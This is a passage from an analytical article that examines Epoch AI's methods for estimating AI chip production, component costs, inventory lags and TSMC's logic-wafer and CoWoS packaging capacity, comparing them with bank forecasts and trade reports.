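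Those figures imply about 14 TPU v7s per wafer, compared with about 15 in the Morgan Stanley note. For Rubin, they imply about 6 per wafer, compared with nearly 13 in the note. Yield alone is unlikely to explain the Rubin difference. Rubin racks also contain CPUs and networking chips made on the same process, and Chiam and colleagues may have set wafers aside for them. If so, the two estimates measure different things, and combining "Rubins per wafer" from one with wafer supply from the other could produce an error of a factor of two.

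Banks usually start from packaging. Chan and colleagues divide the world's CoWoS wafers for 2026 among customers and then among products. They assign 390,000 wafers to the B300, which at 14 chips per wafer gives 5.46 million chips. From that chip count they calculate 1.57 billion gigabytes of memory and 433,000 logic wafers. Any error in the chip count carries over to the memory and logic figures, so those figures cannot be used to confirm it.

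The conversion also depends on how wafers are split among products. In the note, Nvidia gets 875,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026, of which 150,000 go to CPUs and other products outside its main line of AI chips. Multiplying all 875,000 by the B300's 14 chips per wafer would give 12.3 million chips, while the note's own total for B300s, Rubins and H200s is 9.6 million.

The chip specifications in the note are public or close to it. The allocations come from what Morgan Stanley calls its Asian supply chain checks, which outsiders cannot repeat, and the note gives no range of uncertainty for them. The forecasts have also changed considerably. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) reports that Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to need 595,000 wafers in 2026 and to ship 5.4 million chips. Just over nine months later, the bank's wafer forecast was 47% higher and its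 chip forecast 77% higher. The chip forecast may have risen faster because the newer one includes about two million H200s, and 27 of those fit on a wafer. Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise* reports that another bank, UBS, put Nvidia's demand at 678,000 wafers.

Packaging allocations have produced at least one good forecast. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used them to predict that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Epoch AI's count for 2025, based on a total that Amazon later disclosed, is also 1.1 million. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because Epoch AI had to guess how to split the total between years and because chips are packaged before they are delivered. Even so, the forecast was more accurate than Epoch AI's original estimate, which was much higher and based partly on the size of Amazon's data centres.

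### What the components cost

A bill of materials converts the same quantities into a cost per chip. The logic cost is the price of a wafer divided by the number of good chips it yields, and the packaging cost is calculated the same way from the price of a CoWoS wafer. The memory cost is the number of gigabytes per chip times the price per gigabyte. Both the logic and memory costs must include an allowance for failed packages. The total also includes auxiliary parts, such as the circuit board and power delivery.

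Epoch AI assumes a price of about $17,500 for a wafer on the 5 nm family of processes and $17,000 for a CoWoS-L wafer. At those prices, each B300 in the example costs about $1,050 for logic, $1,180 for packaging and $4,800 for memory, or roughly $7,000 before auxiliary parts, which add $250 to $800 per chip in Epoch AI's dataset. Logic costs about $1,740 per B300 on Morgan Stanley's figures, because the bank assumes more wafers per chip and a higher price of about $21,900 per wafer.

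Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts memory at $2,900, packaging at $1,100 and logic at less than 15% of the total. The memory figure is 192 GB at about $15 per GB, so it excludes memory lost in failed packages, which Epoch AI adds separately.

Epoch AI estimated the B200's packaging cost from TSMC's advanced packaging revenue. It estimated how much of that revenue came from CoWoS and how much of the CoWoS revenue came from Nvidia, then divided the result by 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips. It did not also divide by packaging yield, because TSMC's revenue already covers failed packages. One weakness of this method is that Nvidia's share of packaging capacity may differ from its share of packaging revenue. Because Nvidia's packages are complex, Epoch AI let its revenue share be up to 1.3 times its capacity share.

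These are manufacturing costs, so they exclude research, software and Nvidia's profit. Epoch AI estimates that an H200 costs $3,480 to make and a TPU v7 costs $4,600 to $5,500. It also uses costs like these to convert the dollar value of a company's inventory into a number of chips.

Multiplying the cost of each chip by the number produced gives total spending. Epoch AI estimates that spending on components for the four designers' chips rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that memory accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. Each component's share of spending changed as follows, with ranges showing the share if that component's cost is at one end of its 90% interval and all the others are at the opposite end.

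| Component | Q1 2024 | Range | Q4 2025 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 42–62% | 63% | 54–73% |
| Logic | 14% | 10–20% | 13% | 9–19% |
| Packaging | 19% | 12–27% | 15% | 9–22% |
| Auxiliary | 15% | 11–21% | 9% | 7–12% |

The two ranges for memory's share overlap, so the rise is not certain. It would disappear only if Epoch AI underestimated the share in early 2024 and overestimated it in late 2025. An error in the same direction in both periods would leave most of the rise in place. There is also reason to expect a rise, since an H100 carries 80 GB of memory and a B300 carries 288 GB. Quarterly spending on all components grew 5.4-fold between the two dates, from $3.2 billion to $17.4 billion. The shares in the table imply that spending on packaging grew about 4-fold and spending on memory more than 6-fold.

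## Matching sales to the quarter when components were used

Most chips sold in one quarter contain components from an earlier quarter. If analysts assigned those components to the quarter of sale, they would compare them with the wrong quarter's supply. They would also understate how many components a growing company uses, because its factories are already making the larger number of chips it will sell next quarter. Epoch AI corrects for this with a fixed lag and an adjustment for unsold chips.

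### The lag rule

The rule uses the same lags as the earlier B300 example, 10 weeks for logic and 8 for packaging and memory. The plausible ranges are wide, at 8 to 14 weeks for logic, 6 to 10 for packaging and 8 to 16 for memory.

If a company sells chips at a steady rate over a 13-week quarter, TSMC finished the logic for the first ten weeks' sales in the previous quarter and the rest in the quarter of sale. Epoch AI therefore assigns 10/13 of the logic, or 77%, to the previous quarter. The same reasoning gives 8/13, or 62%, for packaging and memory, but Epoch AI simplifies this to two-thirds in the previous quarter and one-third in the quarter of sale.

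Amazon's Trainium2 is a convenient example because it involves no inventory adjustment. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received 335,000 of these chips in the last quarter of 2025 and projects 390,000 for the first quarter of 2026. The table shows how many chips' worth of their components were used in each quarter.

| Chips and components | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 deliveries: logic | 258,000 | 77,000 | – |
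| Q4 deliveries: packaging and memory | 223,000 | 112,000 | – |
| Q1 deliveries: logic | – | 300,000 | 90,000 |
| Q1 deliveries: packaging and memory | – | 260,000 | 130,000 |

Amazon received 335,000 chips in the last quarter of 2025, but it used enough logic for 377,000 and enough packaging and memory for 372,000. About 80% of that logic went into chips delivered the following quarter, so an analyst needs an estimate of sales in early 2026 to estimate component use at the end of 2025.

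Epoch AI's current lag for logic is probably the ten weeks given in its methodology. Its FAQ gives twelve weeks, but appears to describe an earlier version of the model. The FAQ also describes AMD's inventory as coming from year-end accounts, while the methodology uses figures from March 2026. Component spending for 2025 is $53 billion in the FAQ and $52.1 billion in the methodology. However, Epoch AI's changelog lists only the initial release.

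The choice of lag makes little difference for Trainium2. With a twelve-week lag, Amazon's logic use in the last quarter of 2025 is 386,000 chips' worth instead of 377,000, an increase of about 2%. The difference is larger for a new chip whose sales are rising quickly. If a company sells 100,000 of a chip in one quarter and 300,000 in the next, its logic use in the earlier quarter is 254,000 chips' worth with a ten-week lag and 285,000 with a twelve-week lag.

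### Matching each date to the supply figure

Epoch AI measures the logic lag from wafer completion and the packaging lag from entry to the packaging line, to match how it measures the supply of each. Its logic supply estimate is based on TSMC's wafer revenue, which TSMC records when it ships finished wafers, so a chip's logic belongs to the quarter when TSMC completed the wafer. If Epoch AI used the start of fabrication, it would be comparing wafers that TSMC had just begun with revenue from wafers it had just finished.

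CoWoS supply is measured as capacity, in wafers per month. A package uses some of that capacity as soon as it enters the production line, so Epoch AI counts it from that point.

Sales match the quarter of use less closely for memory. Epoch AI estimates memory supply from memory makers' sales but counts memory as used at packaging, which may be long after a chip designer bought it. It corrects part of this mismatch by adding the memory that Nvidia and AMD hold as raw materials.

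An analyst can also shift the supply figures instead of the chip sales. In a separate analysis of supply constraints, Epoch AI compared a year of chip sales with the CoWoS capacity from a window eight weeks earlier, about 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. This gives the share of capacity that went into chips sold during the year, which differs from the share that designers used during the year.

That analysis also added the change in inventory over the year, while the component dataset adds the closing balance. Both can be correct, because the lag rule already removes most of the opening stock from the 2025 figures by moving many of the components in chips sold in early 2025 back into 2024. An analyst who applied the lag rule and then added only the increase in inventory would subtract that stock twice.

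### Converting Nvidia's inventory into chips

When Epoch AI built the dataset, it did not yet have Nvidia's sales for early 2026, so it used Nvidia's inventory on 25 January 2026 instead, assuming that finished and nearly finished chips would sell within about a quarter. This assumption had some support, as S&P Global (2025) quotes Nvidia's management as saying that inventory rose from $11 billion to $15 billion in the quarter to July 2025 to support Blackwell production. Inventory had reached $19.8 billion by 26 October, according to Game Industry Library.

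The January inventory balance of $21.4 billion covers all of Nvidia's products. Epoch AI assumes that 70 to 80% of it relates to AI chips, because they bring in about that share of Nvidia's revenue. It then divides that portion by the production cost of a B300, since companies record inventory at cost. Dividing by the selling price would give about a sixth as many B300s.

The next table shows the balance calculation for an AI chip share of 75%. It uses production costs of $7,500 for a B300 and $6,400 for a B200, and Epoch AI's assumption that B300s make up 80% of the unfinished chips and 75% of the finished Blackwells.

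| Stage | Balance | AI chip share | Equivalent | Components counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8bn | $2.9bn | $1.4bn of HBM, enough for 330,000 B300s | HBM |
| Work in process | $8.8bn | $6.6bn | 910,000 chips | Logic for all; packaging and HBM for 640,000 |
| Finished goods, without H200s | $6.3bn | $4.8bn | 660,000 chips | Logic, packaging and HBM |

For raw materials, Epoch AI assumes that memory makes up half (30 to 70%) of the AI chip share. It assigns 30% of this memory to the third quarter of 2025 and 70% to the fourth, because memory makers were expanding output then.

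Nvidia already held $3.4 billion of raw materials in January 2025. On the same assumptions, that included about $1.3 billion of memory that Nvidia had bought in 2024 or earlier but put into chips in 2025. The lag rule counts this memory in 2025, when it was packaged. An estimate of 2025 purchases should exclude it, which would lower the four designers' memory spending for the year by about 4%.

Work in process is harder to convert, because some unfinished chips consist only of logic while others already have their memory. Epoch AI assumes that a median of 70% have reached packaging, with a range of 55 to 82%. If chips spend one to four weeks in process before packaging and about eight weeks from then on, a steady flow would put 67 to 89% of them at packaging or beyond. The 70% assumption is near the bottom of that range, which is reasonable when production is growing, because more chips are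 then at an early stage.

The count also depends on the cost assigned to each unfinished chip. The table's figure of 910,000 comes from dividing the whole balance by the cost of a complete chip. If 30% of the chips were valued at only their logic cost, about $1,050 each, the same balance would represent about 1.2 million chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia completed 85% of its finished goods in its last fiscal quarter and the rest in the two quarters before it, then applies the usual lags. It assigns all components in work in process to the last calendar quarter of 2025, which probably overstates that quarter because Nvidia counted its stock almost four weeks into 2026. The count excludes chips sold between 1 and 25 January, most of which used components from 2025, so an analyst has to add them separately to avoid an undercount.

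### AMD, Google and Amazon

AMD had already reported its results for the first quarter of 2026, so Epoch AI could estimate AMD's sales for that quarter and apply the lag rule directly. Those sales include most of the chips that were unfinished in December 2025. Adding AMD's work in process would count those chips twice, so Epoch AI leaves it out.

It does add AMD's finished goods from the end of March 2026, because those chips were still unsold after the first quarter. AMD had more trouble selling its chips than Nvidia did, and its AI chip revenue fell between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. AMD's finished goods doubled during 2025, from about $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion, while its work in process grew only 11%.

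AMD's finished goods totalled $2.5 billion in March 2026, which also included CPUs and other products. Instinct AI chips brought in about 21% of AMD's revenue in 2025, but Epoch AI assumes that they made up 40% of inventory, because AMD attributed the year's increase mainly to data centre products. Its range for that share is 15 to 70%, so the Instinct chips in stock could have cost between $0.4 billion and $1.8 billion to make. Epoch AI assigns their production to three quarters, with about 43% of their logic in the last quarter of 2025. It also adds memory from AMD's $752 million of raw materials, assigning 30% of that memory to the same quarter and 70% to the next.

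Google and Amazon have no comparable inventory figures, so Epoch AI projects their deliveries for early 2026 and applies the lag rule to the projections.

For Amazon, the projection extends the growth in Trainium2 deliveries during 2025, which rose from 210,000 in the first quarter to 335,000 in the last, or about 17% a quarter. This gives the 390,000 chips in the earlier example. An error of 30% either way, the range Epoch AI allows, would put Amazon's logic use in the last quarter of 2025 between 287,000 and 467,000 chips' worth. The growth rate is also uncertain because it depends on Epoch AI's estimated split of Amazon's cumulative total. The projection also treats every chip as a Trainium2, although Amazon had begun producing Trainium3.

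For Google, Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's forecast of $10.7 billion in AI chip revenue for its second fiscal quarter of 2026. Broadcom expected networking to make up about 40% of this, which leaves $6.42 billion for custom chips. Epoch AI assigns 85% of that to Google, or about $5.46 billion for TPUs. After converting from Broadcom's fiscal quarters to calendar quarters, it estimates 441,000 TPUs for the first quarter of 2026 (310,000 v7s and 131,000 v6es). The 90% interval is 261,000 to 628,000.

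Epoch AI's later count implies that about 485,000 TPUs shipped in the second quarter of 2026, so the projection for the first quarter was probably close. This is a weak check because both figures rely on Broadcom's revenue.

### Chips that export controls left unsold

Some chips are never sold, or are sold much later than the lag rule assumes. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, is the largest case for which Nvidia published a cost. On 9 April 2025, the US government imposed new controls on it without giving Nvidia time to sell its stock. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 revenue before that date, and another $2.5 billion of sales that it could not ship during the quarter, in its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

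Epoch AI divides a $1.9 billion write-down by the H20's production cost and gets 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which implies a cost of about $2,700 to $3,200 each. Independent reports gave the same range for the number of H20s affected. Nvidia's filing for the quarter confirms the $1.9 billion provision for "H20 product inventory" but doesn't give the number of chips or how many were finished. If the inventory included loose memory or unfinished chips, the number of complete H20s could have been lower.

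The better-known $4.5 billion figure for the H20 charge includes $2.6 billion for orders that Nvidia had placed with suppliers. Using the full amount would give an estimate of 1.4 to 1.7 million chips, many of which had not been made. But excluding the orders may miss some components, because suppliers could have started filling those orders.

Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia completed 9% of the unsold H20s in December 2024, 69% in the first three months of 2025 and 22% in April. Components were used about two months before completion, so almost half of them belong to the last quarter of 2024. These assumptions imply a large increase in production. Nvidia sold about 350,000 H20s in the first quarter of 2025, so with 69% of the unsold chips it would have completed roughly 800,000 in that quarter. If Nvidia had built up the stock more slowly, more of the components would belong to 2024.

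Nvidia later sold some of the H20s. Fortune (2025) reported that sales of H20 inventory outside China brought a $180 million benefit in the quarter to July 2025, and Nvidia earned about $60 million from licensed sales to China. An analyst who added the written-down chips to total sales would count these H20s twice. The January 2026 inventory balance is less of a problem, because a write-down removes most or all of a chip's value from the balance.

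AMD's MI308X, its chip for the Chinese market, shows how large this double-counting can be. Epoch AI reports that AMD wrote down $800 million of these chips in the second quarter of 2025, then reversed $360 million of the write-down in the fourth quarter, when it obtained licences and sold some of the chips. Counting both the full write-down and the later sales would count 45% of the batch twice. Applying the lag rule to those sales would also place the components' use in the second half of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that AMD used them around the start of 2025. Epoch AI therefore counts the whole batch once, at the earlier date, and excludes the fourth-quarter MI308X sales.

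Nvidia had not written off the roughly 700,000 H200s it had in stock at the end of 2025, so they still made up about $2.4 billion of its finished goods, at a production cost of $3,480 each. Epoch AI subtracts this amount before converting the remainder into Blackwells. Otherwise, the calculation above would count the H200s twice, the second time as about 250,000 nonexistent Blackwells.

Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia completed 15% of these H200s in the first quarter of 2025, 22% in the second, 45% in the third and 18% in the fourth. It reasons that Nvidia was unlikely to hold chips for many quarters, but that Blackwell had displaced much of the H200's production by the end of the year. There is little direct evidence for the split. Any of these H200s that Nvidia sells in 2026 will count toward that year's sales, so a dataset extended to 2026 would have to exclude them from that year's component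 use.

### Nvidia's inventory during 2026

Nvidia's later accounts can be used to check whether the January inventory sold within about a quarter. The table combines the January figures with those from Nvidia's filings for April and July. Its last column gives Nvidia's cost of revenue in the following quarter, calculated from revenue and gross margin. For the final two quarters, those inputs come from Nvidia's July-quarter results and secwatch.observer's summary of the October-quarter results.

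| Date | Raw materials | Work in process | Finished goods | Total | Next quarter's cost of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | $3.8bn | $8.8bn | $8.8bn | $21.4bn | $20.5bn |
| 26 April 2026 | $6.6bn | $9.9bn | $9.2bn | $25.8bn | $24.1bn |
| 26 July 2026 | $11.3bn | $13.4bn | $6.9bn | $31.6bn | $29.2bn |

Each inventory balance was only 4 to 8% larger than the cost of everything Nvidia sold in the next quarter. Inventory kept growing because Nvidia added more than it sold, but on average the stock turned over about once a quarter, as Epoch AI assumed. Nvidia attributed much of its growth in the April quarter to "Blackwell 300 products", which fits the assumption that most of the unfinished chips were B300s.

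The H200s are an exception, at least for sales to China. In its April filing, Nvidia reported no revenue from licensed H200 sales and no shipments of Hopper data centre products to China that quarter. In November it still assumed no data centre compute revenue from China in its next forecast, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia may have sold some of the H200s elsewhere, but its accounts would not show it because they do not divide inventory by model. It cannot have written off the whole $2.4 billion stock in the first half of fiscal 2027, because its inventory provisions for all products totalled $1.6 billion in that period. If all 700,000 H200s were still in stock at full cost in July, they would have made up more than a third of finished goods.

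Nvidia's raw materials almost tripled in value between January and July. An analyst extending the estimates into 2026 could not assume that Nvidia held three times as much memory, because some of the increase may reflect higher prices. Nvidia mentioned high memory prices in its April filing, in connection with weak PC demand.

The April results also allow a rough test of the number of chips in the January inventory. Data Center revenue was $75.2 billion, of which about $61 billion came from AI chips if networking and software made up the same shares as in the October 2025 quarter. At Epoch AI's central prices, that is about 1.5 million Blackwells. The lag rule implies that by 25 January, 1.1 million of them had their logic and 980,000 had entered packaging. The inventory calculation gave higher figures of 1.6 million and 1.3 million.

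Selling prices below Epoch AI's estimates could explain most of the difference. At $33,000 per chip, the average implied by Nvidia's count of Blackwells, the April revenue would represent about 1.9 million chips, and the lag rule would give 1.4 million with logic and 1.2 million in packaging. The assumed AI chip share of inventory could also be too high. Nvidia records inventory at cost, and a B300 costs about 17% of its price to make, while Nvidia's total costs were 25% of revenue. AI chips therefore probably make up a smaller share of its inventory than of its revenue. Lowering the assumed share from 75% to about 55% would make the two calculations agree without any change in price.

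## Estimating the total supply of logic wafers and advanced packaging

To calculate Nvidia's share of the world's wafer supply, an analyst needs to know the total supply. TSMC does not publish its wafer counts or packaging capacity, so Epoch AI infers wafer counts from revenue and takes packaging capacity from trade reports.

### Logic wafers from revenue

TSMC's 3 nm process brought in 28% of its wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2025, or $8.01 billion. Epoch AI assumes an average price of $20,000 per wafer:

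$8.01 billion ÷ $20,000 ≈ 400,000 wafers

It then divides by TSMC's assumed 90% share of world capacity, which gives 445,000 wafers worldwide. The same steps for the 5 nm family, with $10.08 billion of revenue and a price of $17,500 per wafer, give 576,000 wafers from TSMC and 640,000 worldwide. For all of 2025, the two families total about 3.8 million wafers worldwide, up from 2.5 million in 2024.

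TSMC reports each process's share as a percentage of wafer revenue, which is smaller than its total revenue. LongYield (2025) gives total revenue of $33.1 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and a 3 nm share of 23%. Applying that share to total revenue would give 381,000 wafers at $20,000 each, 15% more than the 332,000 that Epoch AI calculates from wafer revenue.

Price is the most uncertain input. Epoch AI's range for a 3 nm wafer is $17,000 to $22,000, so TSMC could have shipped from 364,000 to 471,000 wafers in the last quarter of 2025. The methodology is also slightly inconsistent, because it uses a price of about $19,000 to calculate chip production costs, which would put the count at 422,000.

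The assumed price for the 5 nm family may be too low. It includes the 4 nm wafers that Nvidia uses for Blackwell, and Epoch AI itself prices those wafers at $18,500. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #TSMC* reports that Morgan Stanley expected the price of 4 nm wafers to rise from $18,000 to about $20,000 in 2025. If every wafer in the family had cost $20,000, TSMC would have shipped 504,000 in the last quarter, 13% fewer than Epoch AI estimates. The true effect is probably smaller because some customers still buy the older 5 nm versions.

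Epoch AI compares its 3 nm wafer counts for 2025 with SemiAnalysis' estimates. The last column below divides TSMC's revenue by SemiAnalysis' count, which gives the average wafer price at which the two counts would match.

| Quarter | 3 nm revenue | Epoch AI's count | SemiAnalysis' count | Difference | Price at which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $4.87bn | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
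| Q2 2025 | $6.03bn | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Q3 2025 | $6.64bn | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
| Q4 2025 | $8.01bn | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

Epoch AI's count is higher in every quarter, which Epoch AI suggests may be because it assumes a fixed price per wafer. TSMC sells several versions of the 3 nm process, and what a customer pays depends on the version, the volume and the contract. If the average price was $22,000, dividing revenue by $20,000 would overstate the number of wafers by 10%. A fixed price can also distort estimates of growth. If TSMC raised prices by 10% and shipped the same number of wafers, the estimate would show a 10% increase in supply.

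But rising prices alone cannot explain the table, because the price at which the two counts agree was lower at the end of the year than at the start. Either TSMC sold a larger share of cheaper wafers as the year went on, or some of the difference comes from SemiAnalysis' errors. The comparison also gives no information about the 5 nm family, which made up about 60% of the wafers.

Reports of monthly production offer another rough check. According to Wccftech, the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times put 3 nm production at 100,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, rising to between 100,000 and 110,000 during 2025. Epoch AI's count for the last quarter of 2024 is also 100,000 a month. The newspaper expected 160,000 a month by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's count averages 133,000 a month for the last quarter of that year and SemiAnalysis's averages 128,000.

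### From TSMC to the world

The 90% figure for TSMC's share of world capacity comes from analysts who may also have been counting 7 nm wafers. Tom's Hardware notes that TSMC counts 7 nm and below as advanced. Epoch AI covers only 5 nm and below, so it allows for a range of 85 to 95%. That range implies that world supply of 3 nm wafers was between 422,000 and 471,000 in the last quarter of 2025.

Epoch AI's estimate also mixes output with capacity, because it divides the number of wafers TSMC shipped by TSMC's share of global production capacity. The result overstates the world's output if Samsung and Intel, TSMC's only rivals at these processes, used less of their capacity than TSMC did.

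The scaling is unnecessary for some purposes. TSMC makes the logic for all the chips in the dataset, so an analyst could leave out other manufacturers when estimating what share of the wafer supply available to the chips' designers went into those chips. A 10% share of world supply would then become an 11% share of TSMC's supply.

The choice of period has a similar effect. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI assumed that TSMC made a chip's logic about 16 weeks before the sale, so it compared chips sold in 2025 with wafers from roughly September 2024 to August 2025. It estimated the supply at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. The current figures give 3.4 million for that window, 12% less than for calendar 2025. This difference accounts for much of the drop in the four designers' estimated share of logic, from about 12% in the earlier analysis to about 10% in the current one.

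### Packaging capacity on a straight line

Epoch AI starts its CoWoS estimate from trade reports of TSMC's year-end capacity. According to these reports, capacity was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that capacity grew linearly between these dates.

Capacity grew from 37,500 to 70,000 wafers a month during 2025, using the midpoint of each range. The average of 53,750 a month gives 645,000 wafers for the year. The total is 600,000 using the low end of both ranges and 690,000 using the high end. Multiplying the year-end figure by twelve would give 840,000, which is 30% too high because most of the new lines were not in place for the whole year.

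The quarterly figures depend much more on the assumption of steady growth than the annual total does. If TSMC had added all the new capacity at once in the middle of 2025, the total for the year would still be 645,000 wafers, but the second quarter would fall from 149,000 to 112,500 and the third would rise from 173,000 to 210,000. A designer's share of second-quarter capacity would then be about a third higher for the same number of wafers.

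These totals measure capacity, although Epoch AI's launch post for the dataset calls them TSMC's output. Output is lower than capacity when some lines are idle. Epoch AI cites industry reports that CoWoS-S had spare capacity in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs, remained in short supply, a difference that a single total for all CoWoS lines doesn't show.

Logic wafer output can exceed rated capacity. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its 3 nm lines above 100% of rated capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some manufacturing steps to other factories. An analyst who used rated capacity for both components would probably undercount logic wafers and overcount packaging.

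### A discrepancy in the 2024 total

Epoch AI's published results for 2024 do not match its published capacities. It estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers that year, or 53.4% of supply, which implies a total of about 350,000. Interpolating linearly between the midpoints of its capacity ranges gives 312,000. Using each month's closing capacity raises this to 324,000, and averaging the tops of both ranges gives 336,000. For 2025, Nvidia's 377,000 wafers and 58.5% share imply a total of 644,000, almost exactly the interpolated total.

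The methodology also says that capacity rose from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 at the end of 2025. The 2025 figure matches the line's average for the last quarter of that year. The line's average for the last quarter of 2024 is about 34,600, so the 2024 figure is 13% too high, much like the annual total. Epoch AI may have used higher capacities for 2024 than the ones it lists, but it does not explain the difference.

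The discrepancy affects Epoch AI's finding that Nvidia's share of CoWoS rose by five percentage points in 2025. If 2024 supply was 312,000 wafers, Nvidia's share was 60% that year and fell slightly in 2025. Anyone who needs the 2024 shares should take the supply totals from Epoch AI's download package instead of rebuilding them from the year-end capacities.

### How capacity forecasts have changed

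Forecasts of CoWoS capacity have a poor record. *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026) looks back at an August 2023 forecast of 25,000 to 30,000 wafers a month for the whole industry in 2025. The forecasters also thought packaging was unlikely to be a serious bottleneck after 2024. By January 2025, another model projected that TSMC alone would pass 80,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. Later reports put TSMC's figure at about 70,000, so the 2023 forecast was less than half of what TSMC reached and the 2025 forecast was at least 14% too high.

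Forecasts for 2026 also rose. In July 2026, Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) described TSMC's expansion plans in the trade newspaper DIGITIMES. 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), relaying DIGITIMES's reporting, adds that TSMC originally planned 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026 but was now expected to pass 130,000. The market-research firm TrendForce forecast 120,000 to 140,000 (卜, *AI算力瓶颈松动？*), and Morgan Stanley forecast 130,000 in September (金融界, *大摩回击“AI资本开支见顶论”，预计2028年AI半导体资本开支继续“超车”，2.5D封装产能再增50%*, 2026).

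| Forecast or report | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 forecast, whole industry (Bajarin) | 25,000–30,000 | – | – |
| January 2025 forecast (Bajarin) | Over 80,000 | – | – |
| Capacities used by Epoch AI | 65,000–75,000 | 90,000–110,000 | – |
| TrendForce, June 2026 (卜) | – | 120,000–140,000 | Over 60% more |
| DIGITIMES, July 2026 (东方财富网) | 70,000 | Over 130,000 | About 200,000; optimists 240,000–260,000 |
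| Morgan Stanley, September 2026 (金融界) | – | 130,000 | 200,000 |

Extending Epoch AI's estimates into 2026 gives 1.02 million wafers for the year using the capacities Epoch lists, or 1.2 million if TSMC ends the year at 130,000 wafers a month.

The reports present TrendForce's figure as a monthly average for 2026, but it probably describes capacity at the end of the year. To average 130,000 after starting the year at 70,000, capacity would have to reach about 190,000 by December, far above the other forecasts.

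At a symposium in May 2026, TSMC forecast that its CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？* puts capacity in 2022 at about 10,000 wafers a month, and five years of 80% growth would bring that to 189,000. This supports the forecast of 200,000 for 2027, although it depends heavily on the starting figure. Equipment supply was still uncertain in July 2026, when TSMC had not yet divided its orders among suppliers that need at least seven to nine months to deliver.

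### Demand forecasts

Banks also publish forecasts of CoWoS demand, the number of wafers that customers want. In June 2026, Morgan Stanley put demand at 689,000 wafers in 2025, 1.394 million in 2026 and 2.694 million in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *台积电订单排名出炉* (2026). By September it had cut its 2027 forecast by 185,000 wafers, to 2.509 million. Its forecast for AMD fell by the same amount, from 530,000 wafers to 345,000. UBS's forecasts were lower, at 1.307 million for 2026 and 2.475 million for 2027.

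These demand totals are a poor substitute for TSMC's capacity because demand can exceed what TSMC can package, and the totals include other companies' work. 华尔街见闻 cites an estimate that supply in 2027 could fall short by about 700,000 wafers. TSMC's capacity for that year is about 1.98 million wafers, assuming linear growth. Subtracting that from Morgan Stanley's mid-2026 demand forecast also gives a gap of about 700,000. But Morgan Stanley also expected outside packaging firms to grow from 50,000 to 80,000 wafers a month during 2027, which would add about 780,000 wafers and close the gap. TrendForce also expected the shortage to ease that year.

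### CPUs and network chips

Epoch AI's method compares AI chips with all CoWoS capacity, so it works best when the lines package almost nothing else. That is becoming less true. Nvidia uses CoWoS-R, a version with a different kind of interposer, for its Vera CPU, and CoWoS-S for its Quantum and Spectrum network switches. AMD's next server CPU, Venice, also uses CoWoS or similar packaging.

In Morgan Stanley's September forecast, Venice alone accounts for 210,000 of AMD's 345,000 wafers in 2027. An analyst who assumed that all 345,000 were for Instinct AI chips would overestimate the number of those chips by a factor of about 2.5.

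How Nvidia's wafers are split among its products is less clear. 凤凰网 reports a 2027 forecast of 910,000 "chips" for Blackwell and Rubin, but Nvidia sold about that many chips in one quarter of 2025, so the figure almost certainly refers to wafers. Morgan Stanley assigns Nvidia 1.22 million wafers, which would leave about 310,000 for other products. The Vera CPU uses at least 100,000 of these, and switches use some of the rest.

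Venice and Vera would account for at least 12% of CoWoS demand in 2027. If everything Nvidia makes besides Blackwell and Rubin were also a CPU or switch, the share would be 21%. Neither figure includes Broadcom's switch chips, which Morgan Stanley combines with Google's TPUs in its total for Broadcom.

### Packaging outside TSMC

Epoch AI describes CoWoS capacity as essentially controlled by TSMC. This was a reasonable simplification for 2024 and 2025, but there were already exceptions. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia turned to Amkor, an American packaging firm, for H200s intended for China. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said CoWoS capacity remained "extremely tight" when asked about competition in July 2026.

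TSMC gives AI accelerators priority, so makers of server CPUs have turned to Amkor and the Taiwanese firms ASE and SPIL for advanced packaging, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026). In September, Morgan Stanley found that these firms were expanding more slowly than it had expected and that TSMC would have to provide about 80,000 wafers for AMD's Venice CPU in 2027. It cut its Venice forecast from 5.6 million CPUs to 4.4 million and warned that TSMC's work on Venice would take some capacity from AMD's AI chips.

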